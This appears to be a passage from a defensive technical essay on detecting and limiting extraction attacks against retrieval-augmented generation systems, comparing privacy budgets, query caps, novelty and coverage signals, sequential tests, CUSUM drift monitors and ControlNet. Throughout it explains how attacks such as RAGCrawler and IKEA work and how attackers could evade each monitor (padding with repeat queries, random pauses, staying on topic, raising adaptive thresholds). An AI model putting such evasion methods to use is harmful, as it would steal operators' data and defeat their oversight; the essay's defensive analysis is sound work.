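Differential privacy offers a more formal way to limit what a series of answers reveals. In its simplest form, a system is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one document changes the probability of any possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, so a small ε gives strong protection. The system must add randomness to its answers to provide this guarantee, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues only measure privacy loss and leave the answers unchanged.

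A privacy guarantee for one answer is weak protection against someone who asks hundreds of questions. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system with a per-answer guarantee. It drafts an answer from each retrieved document separately, selects keywords that recur across the drafts, with some randomness, and writes the final answer from those keywords alone. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how such systems track their privacy budgets, reports that this system starts to outperform a model without retrieval at an ε of about 2 per answer. The ε values add up to 200 after 100 answers, and the best general accounting method reduces this total only to about 192.

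*Private-RAG* (2025) instead gives each document its own privacy budget for the whole stream of queries. Each time a document is relevant enough to a question, the system deducts a fixed ε from its budget, and it stops using the document before the budget is exceeded. If the budget allows M deductions, the document's total privacy loss stays at or below Mε, no matter how many questions arrive. *ScoreShield* (2026) summarises the results as about 100 queries answered under a total ε of 10.

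In those tests M was 1, according to Zhang, so each document could contribute to only one answer. This would severely limit a support assistant. Once the first customer had asked about stalled replication, the assistant could not use the same tickets to help the next fifty customers with that fault. An attacker crawling the collection would also make its documents unavailable to everyone else.

A per-client budget would avoid this by tracking each client's use of each document separately. Each client could then draw on the replication ticket M times, and the guarantee of Mε would apply to what that client sees. If two clients pooled their answers, the guarantee would weaken to 2Mε. The idea follows from the mathematics, but none of the five systems that Zhang compares works this way, so it remains untested.

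The guarantee also has practical limits. Zhang notes that a document-level ε of 10 can rise to 200 for a patient with twenty records, and that the guarantee is lost altogether if the interface displays its source passages. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single document, so an attacker can still learn a repair procedure that appears in fifty tickets. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to protecting individual patients than to protecting a commercial archive.

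### Evidence from attacks with a fixed number of queries

No published experiment appears to test a rate limit or a distinct-chunk budget against RAG extraction. Qi and colleagues include neither in their benchmark of defences, and Wang and colleagues say that a wider range of query budgets still needs testing. However, researchers routinely give attackers a fixed number of queries, and the resulting curves of coverage against queries are the nearest substitute.

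An operator can use such a curve to estimate how much one client could extract before reaching a cap. On the Healthcare sample of 1,000 documents used by Yao and colleagues, RAGCrawler covered 50% after 209 queries and IKEA after 212. At 100 queries a day, either attack would reach 50% on the third day. RAGCrawler progressed much more slowly after that, so a total cap of 500 queries would have taken effect only after the most productive part of the attack.

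Attackers who know about a cap may do better than these curves suggest, because they can choose a method that extracts the most within it. Coşğun and colleagues designed SNAPRAG for this situation and report extraction rates 7.7% to 19.9% higher than the strongest rival's when queries are limited. There is also a theoretical reason to think caps won't disrupt an attacker's planning. Yao and colleagues prove that always choosing the query with the largest expected gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible strategy's expected coverage for the same number of queries. A real attacker can only estimate those gains, but can follow the same rule whether the cap is 100 or 1,000.

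Results on copying language models are a poor substitute for these curves. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that larger query budgets did not steadily improve the copy. With one method, the copy's capability fell most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Coverage of a knowledge base cannot fall as queries increase, because the client keeps the chunks it has already retrieved.

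The curves include no data from honest clients, so they don't show how many customers a cap would block. An operator can get that figure from its own logs by counting the clients who would have exceeded a proposed cap last month.

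## The case for judging a client's queries as a set

A query cap stops every client at the same number of queries, so an engineer who asks 250 questions about one product uses as much of the allowance as an extractor who asks 250 questions across the whole knowledge base. Query-set anomaly detection tries to distinguish them by what each client's queries have in common and what they retrieved.

### Why efficiency leaves a pattern

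An extractor with a limited number of queries wants each one to retrieve something new. Yao and colleagues state this formally. If R is the set of documents a client has already retrieved and Y is the set that the next query retrieves, the value of that query to the attacker is

gain = |Y \ R|

which is the number of documents in Y that are not in R. RAGCrawler tries to choose the query with the largest expected gain at every step. Adding up the gains over all queries and dividing by the number of documents retrieved, repeats included, gives the novelty rate. The attacker's goal and the operator's warning sign are therefore the same quantity, and a more efficient attack has a higher novelty rate.

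RAGCrawler has no access to chunk identifiers, so it has to estimate the gain by converting each answer into a small graph of subjects and relations and counting how many are new. The operator can read the exact gain from the retrieval log, but even a rough estimate would let an attacker deliberately keep the novelty rate low.

The argument also depends on honest clients behaving differently from attackers. Someone with a replication fault asks follow-up questions, which retrieve many of the same tickets, and stops when the fault is fixed. This pattern is plausible for a support assistant, but less so for a research tool whose users want to read widely.

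### What an operator can measure

The simplest signals are volume and timing, which require only a client identifier and a clock. One useful statistic is the standard deviation of the gaps between queries divided by the mean gap. It is near 0 for a script that sends a query every 20 seconds, about 1 for queries that arrive at random, and above 1 for people who ask several questions and then leave for the day. An attacker can imitate human timing by adding random pauses, and can keep volume low by spreading 256 queries over a month, which is fewer than nine a day. Timing therefore mostly identifies attackers who make no effort to hide, and it can also flag honest customers who run scheduled scripts.

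Similarity between queries is more informative, but extractors stand out by repeating themselves too little. RAGCrawler discards any question whose similarity to an earlier one is 0.8 or more. Yao and colleagues found that it worked best with a threshold near 0.8, since higher values let through more redundant questions and lower ones often ended the attack too early. IKEA abandons a line of questioning when a query or an answer is too similar to a previous one. Honest clients often rephrase a question that got a poor answer. If we assume that 15% of their questions closely repeat an earlier one, only about one client in 670 would ask 40 questions without a repeat. However, the operator's embedding model may score similarity differently from the attacker's, and an attacker could add some rephrased questions to evade the check.

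To measure how widely a client ranges, the operator can group the chunks into topic clusters and calculate the entropy of the client's retrievals:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the client's retrieved chunks that belong to cluster i, and e^H is the effective number of clusters. A client with 90% of retrievals in one cluster and 10% in another has an effective number of 1.4, while a client who draws equally on 50 clusters has 50. RAGCrawler should score high because it gives a bonus to subjects it has rarely chosen. IKEA should score lower because it concentrated on a few dense regions in the map by Yao and colleagues. A helpdesk account that hundreds of employees share would also score high.

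The novelty rate and coverage both depend on chunk identifiers. Novelty can show what a client is doing now, if the operator calculates it over recent queries, and coverage shows how much the client has accumulated. The strongest reason to prefer these two signals is that an attacker can easily change the timing or wording of queries, but can lower the novelty rate only by retrieving fewer new chunks per query.

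If neighbouring chunks overlap by half, an honest client who reads one guide appears to keep finding new material, so the operator may want to count documents or groups of near-identical chunks instead of individual chunks. Rebuilding the index can also give every chunk a new identifier, and every returning client will then look like an extractor unless the operator maps the old identifiers to the new ones.

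### Novelty fades as a small collection runs out

In tests by Yao and colleagues, RAGCrawler's overall novelty rate had fallen to 6.7% after 1,000 queries. At that point, an alarm for high novelty would have missed the client, even though it had retrieved two thirds of the collection.

Yao and colleagues also report how many queries RAGCrawler needed to reach each level of coverage against one of the language models. The table shows the novelty rate at each stage, calculated from these counts for 1,000 documents with 10 retrieved per query.

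| Stage of the attack | NFCorpus | Healthcare | SciDocs | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% coverage | 25% | 24% | 11% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 60% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 60% to 70% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 70% to 80% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | Not reached |
| 80% to 90% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | Not reached |

An operator might see slightly higher rates, because Yao and colleagues count a query that the system declined to answer as retrieving nothing.

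Some of this decline is unavoidable. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected gain from any given query cannot rise as the client's history grows. But running out of unseen documents would not by itself make novelty fall this fast. Between 50% and 60% coverage, 40% to 50% of the documents were still unseen, so about 45% of documents drawn at random would have been new. RAGCrawler's rate was 8.3% at best, probably because it had already found the documents that match many questions. Adjusting the novelty rate for the share of the collection still unseen would therefore not restore the signal.

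Pirates of the RAG, a verbatim attack, shows the same decline. *LeakDojo* (2026), a study of leakage from RAG systems, reports that the attack covered 30.4% of a collection after 500 queries, 47.0% after 1,000 and 62.7% after 2,000. Per query, the second 500 added 55% as much new material as the first 500, and the last 1,000 added 26% as much.

A client's coverage, the share of the collection its queries have retrieved so far, can only rise. If one product's tickets make up 15% of a collection, a client whose questions retrieve only those tickets can't exceed 15% coverage, even after thousands of queries. Coverage also rises with ordinary use, so the operator should compare clients who have made similar numbers of queries.

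Which signal is more useful therefore depends on the size of the collection. On HealthCareMagic, at least 87% of what IKEA retrieved in 256 queries was new, but its coverage was only 0.8%. In a collection that large, coverage would give little warning, while novelty might give much more. In a collection of 1,000 documents, coverage is more useful after the first few hundred queries.

### A test that updates after every query

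An operator can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to judge a client without waiting for a fixed number of queries. The test updates a score after each observation and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a query counts as novel when most of the chunks it retrieves are new to the client. Honest users' queries are novel with probability 0.5 and extractors' with probability 0.85. The extractors' figure is close to IKEA's efficiency on HealthCareMagic, but the honest figure is a guess. After each query, the operator adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the client's score:

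- novel query: ln(0.85 / 0.50) = +0.53
- other query: ln(0.15 / 0.50) = −1.20

Let α be the acceptable false-alarm rate, here 0.1%, and β the acceptable share of missed extractors, here 10%. Wald's thresholds are then

flag at ln((1 − β) / α) = ln 900 = 6.80

clear at ln(β / (1 − α)) = −2.30

The test clears a client whose first two queries are repeats and flags one whose first 13 are novel. An extractor's score rises by an average of 0.85 × 0.53 − 0.15 × 1.20, or about 0.27, per query, so it takes about 25 queries to reach the alarm threshold of 6.80. An exact calculation, which includes extractors that the test wrongly clears, gives an average of about 24. At four chunks per query, 25 queries can retrieve at most 100 chunks, or 1% of a 10,000-chunk collection.

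The result depends heavily on the guess about honest users. The next table uses the same division, with extractors fixed at 0.85 and the same error targets.

| Honest users' probability of a novel query | Extractor's average gain per query | Approximate queries before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.270 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 0.149 | 46 |
| 0.70 | 0.061 | 111 |
| 0.75 | 0.030 | 229 |
| 0.80 | 0.008 | 812 |
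| 0.85 | 0 | Never |

By the 812th query, an extractor could have retrieved up to 3,248 chunks, almost a third of the collection. At 0.85, both kinds of client are equally likely to send novel queries, so the score doesn't change and no threshold can tell them apart.

An honest client would also face a false-alarm rate above 0.1%, because that figure applies to only one run of the test. An operator has to start a new run after clearing a client. Otherwise, an extractor could behave well for a few queries and then proceed unwatched. In the original example, the test clears an honest client after about eight queries on average. An honest client with 300 queries would therefore go through about 37 runs and have about a 3.6% chance of at least one false alarm.

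### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation assumes that queries are independent. Real questions come in runs, because a person who turns to an unfamiliar subject asks several novel questions in succession. In an extreme case, every client asks five questions per subject, and either all five are novel or none is. An honest client who begins with three unfamiliar subjects will then ask 15 novel questions in a row and set off the alarm at the thirteenth. If each subject has a 0.5 probability of being unfamiliar, this happens to one honest client in eight. If the queries were independent, only one in 8,192 would start with 13 novel queries.

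At the extreme, the operator could score each subject once instead of every query. The false-alarm rate would then return to its target, but the alarm would take about 25 subjects, or 125 queries, to trigger.

The test also assumes that each kind of client has a constant probability of a novel query. New clients break this assumption because they have no history, so their early queries are almost all novel. The operator can reduce this problem by comparing a client's tenth query with other clients' tenth queries. Extractors also break the assumption because their rate of novel queries falls over time. On a small collection, an attacker who went undetected during the early queries would soon have a novelty rate too low for this test to detect.

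An attacker who knows about the test can pad the attack with repeated questions. If 85% of the attack's real queries are novel, adding seven repeats to every ten real queries lowers the novelty rate to 50%, the same as honest use. The attack then takes 1.7 times as many queries, which slows it down, particularly alongside a rate limit, but the test no longer detects it. Padding doesn't reduce coverage, so a distinct-chunk budget would still stop this client at the same point.

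### Query auditing in statistical databases

Researchers faced an earlier version of this problem in the 1970s, in databases that released totals and averages but kept individual records secret. Under one simple protection, called query-set size control, the database refused any query that covered fewer than k or more than N − k of its N records, where k was a set minimum.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how to defeat this control with permitted queries. Suppose a company has 40 women and 60 men, k is 10, and an attacker wants the salary of one man. The attacker asks for four totals:

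| Query | People | Total salary (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| All women, plus the target | 41 | 2,090 |
| All men, plus the target (already among them) | 60 | 3,100 |
| All women | 40 | 2,000 |
| All men | 60 | 3,100 |

Adding the first two totals and subtracting the last two leaves 90, the target's salary. The group "women" is the tracker, a set large enough to hide one person in. Each query passes the size check, so only comparing the queries reveals the leak.

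Overlap control makes that comparison by refusing any query that shares more than r records with an earlier one. It blocks this attack because two of the attack's queries share 40 women. It also sets a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, similar to the one for rate limits. To isolate one person in a group of at least k, the attacker must account for the other k − 1, and each query after the first can cover at most r of them. The attacker therefore needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r queries, or ten when k is 10 and r is 1.

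This control also blocks honest analysts who ask overlapping questions. For example, a manager who has seen the total for the whole company can't then see the total for one department. The database must store every earlier query, and two people can evade the control by pooling their answers.

Refusals can leak information too, as Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim pointed out in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Suppose a database has revealed that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is 90, and someone then asks for the highest among Ann and Bob. If the database refuses only when the answer would reveal someone's salary, the refusal shows that Carol earns 90. Similarly, a RAG attacker who is blocked could learn roughly where the operator's threshold lies.

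These controls look for queries that overlap almost completely, which a tracker needs. A RAG extractor wants queries that hardly overlap, so overlap control applied unchanged to a support assistant would block the customer who keeps asking about one fault and let an efficient extractor through. The practice of auditing queries together still carries over to RAG.

### Model stealing and stateful detectors

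Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning in *PRADA*, which detects clients who copy an image classifier by collecting its answers. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that the classifier put in the same category. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The attacks of the time generated artificial images by making regular changes to a few starting ones, which distorted the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when a standard statistical test detects this distortion.

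PRADA fails against attackers who send natural images, because the distances between their queries then resemble those of ordinary use. IKEA and RAGCrawler both use a language model to write natural questions. Yao and colleagues say they avoided simple templates because detectors that link a client's queries could easily flag templated questions. A RAG detector that looks only at queries may therefore fail in the same way as PRADA, but chunk identifiers record what the questions retrieved, however natural they sound.

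Blacklight (2022) and similar stateful detectors store earlier queries and look for near-copies. They were designed to stop attackers who send a classifier many slightly altered images in search of one it misclassifies. In 2023, researchers showed that attackers who adapt to the defence could defeat these detectors. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), the adaptive attack adjusts the direction and size of its alterations until each image falls outside the detector's similarity threshold.

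*Query Provenance Analysis* proposes to solve this with a graph in which each query is a node. The detector links a new query to the most similar earlier ones and weights each link by their similarity. It then judges the pattern of links instead of one distance, and the paper claims that this withstands the adaptive attack.

Yao and colleagues consider this approach promising against RAG extraction but have not tested it. Five of them also worked on *Query Provenance Analysis*, so their recommendation is not independent. The graph would also have to detect a different pattern, because someone searching for a misclassified image sends a chain of close variants, whereas RAGCrawler filters them out. The graph may therefore link RAGCrawler's queries more weakly than those of a customer who rephrases the same question.

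### RAG detectors since 2025

Most recent work still checks one query or one answer at a time. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes CanaryRAG as the first systematic study of detection-based defences against RAG extraction. CanaryRAG checks for planted marker strings while the model writes an answer, but does not track clients over time. *LeakDojo* tests a filter that classifies each query as safe, unsafe or unknown, and removes adversarial instructions from the unsafe ones. A benign-looking extraction query contains no such instructions, so the filter has nothing to remove.

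Wang and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of queries, but it performed poorly against IKEA. They describe its input as sequential information and don't mention chunk identifiers. No published RAG detector appears to use the identifiers of the chunks each client has retrieved, so the strongest form of the proposal, based on novelty and coverage, has not been tested directly.

This may be partly because few researchers study the relevant attacker. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on RAG defences. Only 16 consider an attacker who is an authorised user, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries. In 51 papers, the attacker gets a single query, so a set-based detector would have nothing to compare.

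Liu and colleagues' experiments show that checking each answer separately can miss a cumulative loss. In their test, a guard removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document, while an attacker could adjust each query based on the previous answer. With one of the language models, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three, even though the guard prevented long verbatim copying throughout. The test covered only 40 documents, and three queries about one document are very different from slow extraction.

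Another test used a guard that checks everything a client has received in a session. The attacker asked for a passage in four pieces, one per turn. Without a guard, the attack could copy 39 passages with one language model and 52 with another. The guard that checked each answer separately let through 1 of the 39 and 4 of the 52, while the session guard let through none. These numbers are too small to estimate how much the session history helps. The session guard also looks for copied wording, so it would not stop paraphrases.

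A detector built on chunk identifiers could also look for attempts to find out whether a particular document is in the knowledge base. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes a way to do this by asking several different questions about the document's contents. If the document is there, most of the questions should retrieve it. An alarm for high novelty would miss this attacker, because the questions all concern one document. An operator worried about both attacks would also need to watch for unusually low novelty, but many honest customers who keep asking about a stubborn fault would look the same.

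## The case for watching how the meaning of queries moves

Novelty and coverage both depend on a log of retrieved chunks, which many operators don't keep. Semantic drift monitoring can work from query text alone, by tracking where a client's query vectors lie and how they move. Rewording a question usually changes its vector only slightly, so paraphrasing does little to hide what a client is asking about. The operator can also score a query before retrieval, whereas coverage rises only afterwards.

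### Three measurements called semantic drift

Researchers use the term for several different quantities. One is the distance of a query from a reference point:

d(q) = 1 − cos(E(q), c), where c = (1/n) Σ E(qᵢ)

Here c is the average vector of n reference queries. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) applies this formula to a model's answers to find models with hidden harmful behaviour. It expresses each distance in standard deviations from the average for safe answers. The same calculation works for queries, but the operator has to choose the reference. If c comes from the whole service's normal traffic, d(q) shows whether a client has left the usual topics. If c comes from the client's own past queries, d(q) shows a change in habits, such as when someone takes over an established account. The client's own past is of little use against an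 account opened for extraction, because its earlier queries were also part of the extraction.

Another measurement follows the path from query to query. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, define

step(t) = 1 − cos(E(qₜ₋₁), E(qₜ))

path length = step(2) + step(3) + … + step(T)

They used these quantities to study when persistent challenges make a model abandon a correct answer. Larger single steps were associated with a higher risk of failure and longer total paths with a lower risk, so one measure can't replace the other. Path length also grows with every query and doesn't show how widely a client's queries range. A client who alternates between two questions 0.5 apart accumulates a path length of 49.5 in 100 queries without reaching a third subject.

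The last measurement looks inside the language model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ControlNet*, a separate group from the one that built RAGCrawler, compare a query's activations with those of known legitimate queries, which they call anchors:

ASI(q) = Σⱼ ‖a(q) − a(qⱼ)‖²

ASI stands for activation shift index. The vector a(q) holds the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads the query together with the system prompt and the retrieved documents, so the score is available only after retrieval. Expanding the squares gives n‖a(q) − ā‖² plus a constant, where ā is the average of the n anchors. At any one layer, ASI therefore ranks queries by their distance from a normal centre, as d(q) does, but in the model's internal space.

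### Adding up small movements

An attacker who moves away from normal topics gradually may never send a query that looks odd. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − κ), starting from S₀ = 0

Here xₜ is the drift measured for query t, μ₀ is its normal average and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which applies CUSUM to electricity demand, sets κ to half the smallest rise worth detecting. This choice follows from Wald's sequential test, because for normally distributed measurements the evidence that the average has risen by δ is proportional to x − μ₀ − δ/2.

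CUSUM is in effect Wald's test restarted whenever the evidence favours honest use, so it never clears a client for good. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a client also cannot use a long run of honest queries to offset suspicious ones later.

In this invented session, xₜ is the query's distance from a support assistant's normal topics. The distance normally averages 0.30, and the operator wants to detect a rise of 0.10, so κ is 0.05. Each query therefore adds its distance minus 0.35. The value of h is 0.30.

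| Query | Distance | Change | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.41 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.38 | +0.03 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.44 | +0.09 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.42 | +0.07 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.43 | +0.08 | 0.37 (alarm) |

A filter that flags single queries above 0.50 would have missed this client. An average could miss it too. If the client had first asked 100 ordinary questions with an average distance of 0.30, the average over all 110 would be only 0.307. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which scores attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, argues for adding up evidence instead of averaging it.

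Measuring these distances from a fixed point matters because each query in a slow drift is close to the one before. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that go wrong gradually, where a statistic with a short memory never crosses its threshold.

A threshold of 0.30 would be too low. Suppose honest distances are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08. By the statistician David Siegmund's standard approximation, an honest client would then set off a false alarm every 590 queries on average, and about 40% of honest clients who ask 300 questions would set off at least one. Doubling the threshold to 0.60 lengthens the interval to about 65,000 queries and reduces the share of clients with a false alarm to about 0.5%. A client whose average distance has risen to 0.40 would be caught after about 13 queries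 instead of 7. This large reduction in false alarms for six extra queries is the best argument for CUSUM. However, real questions come in runs, so false alarms would be more frequent than estimated here.

### ControlNet

ControlNet is the most developed drift detector built for RAG. It sits between the retriever and the language model, computes a query's ASI against the anchors for that client, and rejects the query if the distance exceeds a threshold. In practice, a decision tree classifies queries from their ASI scores. ControlNet needs access to the model's activations, so operators can use it with a model they run themselves but not with a commercial interface that returns only text.

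Yao, Shi and colleagues tested it with three open models (Llama3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B) against five threats. Clients carry out the first three threats in the table, and people who supply documents to the knowledge base carry out the other two. The unauthorised-access test used MedicalSys, a set of more than 20,000 hospital records and questions divided among four staff roles. The other tests used FinQA (financial reports), HotpotQA (general knowledge) and MS MARCO (web searches).

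| Threat | What the attacker attempts | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Extract the system prompt | 0.950–0.985 | 0.949–0.985 |
| Data exfiltration | Command the model to disclose private data | 0.984–0.996 | 0.990–0.996 |
| Unauthorised access | Ask for another role's records | 0.909–0.915 | 0.670–0.723 |
| Knowledge poisoning | Plant false information | 0.915–0.997 | 0.858–0.997 |
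| Conversation hijacking | Plant text that diverts the answer | 0.967–0.999 | 0.924–0.997 |

The data exfiltration test used 1,000 prompts based on ten classic types of malicious instruction, so its high scores are weak evidence about slow extraction. The unauthorised access test is closer because its queries are ordinary questions, such as a doctor asking what the hospital spent on equipment. Accuracy on that test fell to between 0.67 and 0.72, which Yao, Shi and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the different roles' material. AUC stayed above 0.9, which suggests that the chosen cut-off was a poor fit for this threat. A slow extractor is even harder to distinguish from a normal user, because the client is entitled to ask about every subject involved. The IKEA attack largely evaded a detector that Wang and colleagues based on ControlNet.

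Two other results suggest that ControlNet partly recognises how attackers phrase their commands, and benign-query extraction contains no such commands. ControlNet worked best on the model's early layers, which stay close to the raw input. For reconnaissance on HotpotQA, AUC fell from 0.99 at the first layer to 0.94 at the last. When Yao, Shi and colleagues replaced five words of each query with synonyms, AUC dropped by more than 0.1 in every test for data exfiltration but barely changed for unauthorised access.

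The experiments used between 200 and 2,000 anchors, and larger sets helped slightly. If the operator takes anchors from each client's own history, a new client must ask 200 questions before monitoring can begin, and IKEA's main experiments lasted only 256 questions. Anchors shared across a role or the whole service avoid this delay but represent each client less accurately.

Detection alone leaves the answers unchanged, but ControlNet also includes ProNet, a small trained network that adjusts the model's activations to steer it away from harmful responses. This affects normal answers too. On Llama3-8B, the only model tested for this, the F1-score, which measures overall similarity to reference answers, fell by 0.01 on FinQA and HotpotQA and by 0.02 on MS MARCO. Recall, which reflects how much of the reference answer's meaning appears in the system's answer, fell further, from 0.88 to 0.79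 on FinQA and from 0.88 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, while precision rose by 0.05 on both. Customers may therefore get answers that leave more out. The scores don't account for honest questions that the detector wrongly rejects.

ControlNet evaluates each query separately, and Yao, Shi and colleagues leave temporal context to future work. A client could therefore send 300 queries that each fall just below the threshold without consequence. An operator could feed the ASI scores into a CUSUM monitor, but nobody appears to have tested this on RAG extraction.

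The closest experiment concerns jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its safety rules over several turns. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts a model's activations into a risk score for each turn and adds up the scores with CUSUM. The experiment compared attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics, so topic alone could not distinguish them. Across three benchmarks, AUC was between 0.908 and 0.915, and the alarm came just over one turn before the model complied. This is good evidence that a series of weak internal signals can reveal an attack. But SafeDream was trained on labelled attacks that all led towards a harmful answer, which slow extraction does not. Its false positive rate was also high, at 6.6% to 8.0%.

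### Extractors who stay on topic

An efficient extractor has little reason to drift, because questions outside the service's subject retrieve little of value. IKEA is designed to stay on topic. It begins with keywords that meet a minimum similarity to the service's topic and writes questions that stay close to them. When a question draws a refusal or an unrelated answer, IKEA becomes less likely to choose similar keywords again. Each such failure multiplies a keyword's weight by e^(−βp), where p is the penalty and β controls how strongly it counts. Wang and colleagues added this step to avoid wasting queries, but it also keeps the attack close to the service's normal topics.

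A distance monitor is therefore best at catching campaigns that wander, as RAG-Thief's did, and those waste many of their queries anyway. It should also catch crude attacks such as random text, which Qi and colleagues list among the ways attackers steer a retriever, because random text should lie far from any customer's question. So should the broad opening questions of an IKEA attacker who doesn't know the topic, which come from 20 randomly chosen Wikipedia categories. If those questions had distances of 0.80 in the invented service above, each would add 0.45, and the monitor would catch the client on the second query even with the higher threshold of 0.60.

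Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how well drift distinguishes harmful sessions from harmless ones on the same topic. They scored 240 synthetic eight-turn chats by each chat's greatest distance from the user's opening intent. The AUC was 0.553 (95% confidence interval 0.482 to 0.636), so the score may have been no better than chance. At a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones.

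The results varied widely by type of attack. AUC was 0.992 for users who split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces and 1.000 for users who wore down the model's refusals. It was 0.000 for users who collected scattered facts about a person, the closest of the three to slow extraction, meaning that every harmless session drifted further than every harmful one. These extreme values probably result largely from the templates that generated the chats, so an operator shouldn't expect the same numbers. But they show that someone patiently gathering information can drift less than an honest user.

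### Measuring spread within the topic

Defenders can reply that an extractor who stays on topic still has to visit all of it. The operator could measure how widely a client's queries spread around their own average:

V = 1 − ‖(1/n) Σ uᵢ‖²

Here uᵢ is the vector of query i, scaled to length 1. V is 0 if all the queries have the same meaning, and for a long history it is close to the average distance between pairs of the client's queries.

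Suppose every query from two clients is at a distance of 0.30 from the service's centre, which is normal for the service. The first client asks about a single fault, and its queries have an average similarity of 0.85, so V is about 0.15. The second client's queries are spread evenly in all directions around the centre. Their components perpendicular to the centre cancel, which leaves an average vector of length 0.70 and a V of 1 − 0.70², or 0.51. A distance monitor gives both clients the same score, although V is more than three times as high for the second.

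Honest users who browse widely are hard to tell from extractors, as they are with topic entropy. A shared helpdesk account will have a V about as high as that of the service's traffic as a whole, and a trainee working through the manual may score higher. An alarm set below the V of the whole population flags the helpdesk, but one set above it misses an extractor who imitates the normal mix of topics. The measure still has some promise because most customers ask about a few common faults, so an extractor who also seeks out documents on rare ones could spread more widely than the population does. No published experiment appears to have tried this on RAG clients.

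The path might add something that V misses. After a successful query, IKEA chooses a new keyword as different as possible from the last question, while keeping its similarity to the last answer at least a fixed fraction γ of the question's similarity to that answer. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the attacker's language model could generate every allowed keyword, the chosen one would sit exactly at this limit. The operator has both questions and answers, so it could look for clients whose successive queries keep nearly the same ratio between these two similarities. Honest users would be unlikely to produce this pattern by accident, but an attacker could hide it by varying γ.

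### When everyone's questions change

Operators of AI services often monitor data drift, a change in the questions that the whole user population asks. For example, thousands of customers may start asking about a new feature after a software release. Operators compare this month's traffic with last month's to check whether the system still suits its users. Extraction monitoring instead compares one client with a baseline, which becomes wrong when the whole population's questions change.

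*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as a search for change points and notes that the operator sets the alarm threshold to control false alarms under a reference regime. When normal behaviour moves away from that regime, the intended false-alarm rate no longer holds. The table shows how sensitive CUSUM is to such a shift in the invented service, using the threshold of 0.60 and the same approximation as before.

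| Rise in all clients' average distance | Average queries between false alarms | Honest clients flagged within 300 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 2,300 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 75 | 98% |

A rise of 0.05 uses up the whole allowance, so random variation alone soon pushes the total over the threshold. The operator would get many false alarms just after a release, when honest customers most need help. Trained detectors can also fail on unfamiliar traffic. Mishra and colleagues found that one version of their detector raised more false alarms on ordinary public chats that differed from its training data.

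One remedy is to raise the threshold after each alarm and lower it slightly after each query that triggers none, so that alarms settle at a chosen long-run rate. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes this for groups of AI agents, although its printed formula has the inequality reversed and would raise the threshold after quiet periods. Running a separate adaptive threshold for each client is risky, because a patient extractor could gradually raise it until extraction passes as normal.

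It is safer to subtract the current average for all clients from each client's distance. If a release raises everyone's distance by 0.05, the subtraction removes the rise. It works less well when the change is uneven. If a tenth of clients install the release and their distances rise by 0.10, the overall average rises by only 0.01, and those clients still appear to have drifted by 0.09. The operator could compare them with others on the same version, but a small group gives a less reliable average, and an extractor in the group would have more influence on it.

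## The case for changing the answers instead of watching the clients

The monitors described so far work only if the operator can tell extraction from honest use and link queries to a client. An operator who doubts either can instead reduce how much each answer reveals. This works from the first query, is as effective against an attacker with fifty accounts as against one with a single account, and doesn't require the operator to accuse any customer of theft. The amount an attacker extracts is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the amount each answer reveals, so halving what each answer reveals slows extraction about as much as halving a query cap, and a customer who needs 300 answers still gets them.

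It is difficult to make answers less useful to attackers without also making them less useful to customers. This is feasible against verbatim extraction, because customers rarely need a stored passage word for word. It is harder against benign-query extraction, because the attacker, like a customer, wants a correct answer to a sensible question.

### Planting markers in the retrieved text

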